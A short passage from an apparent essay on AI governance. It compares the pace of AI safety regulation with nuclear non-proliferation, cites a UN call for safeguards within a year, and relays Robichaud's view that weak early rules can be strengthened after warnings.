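All of this would have to happen much faster than it did for nuclear weapons. Robichaud says a strong non-proliferation system took about three decades to build, with alarms such as India's nuclear test along the way. In November 2026 the head of the United Nations urged countries to set up AI safety safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). Robichaud advises people not to despair if the first rules are weak, because governments can strengthen them after warnings. This advice is sensible if AI's early failures are small enough to learn from.
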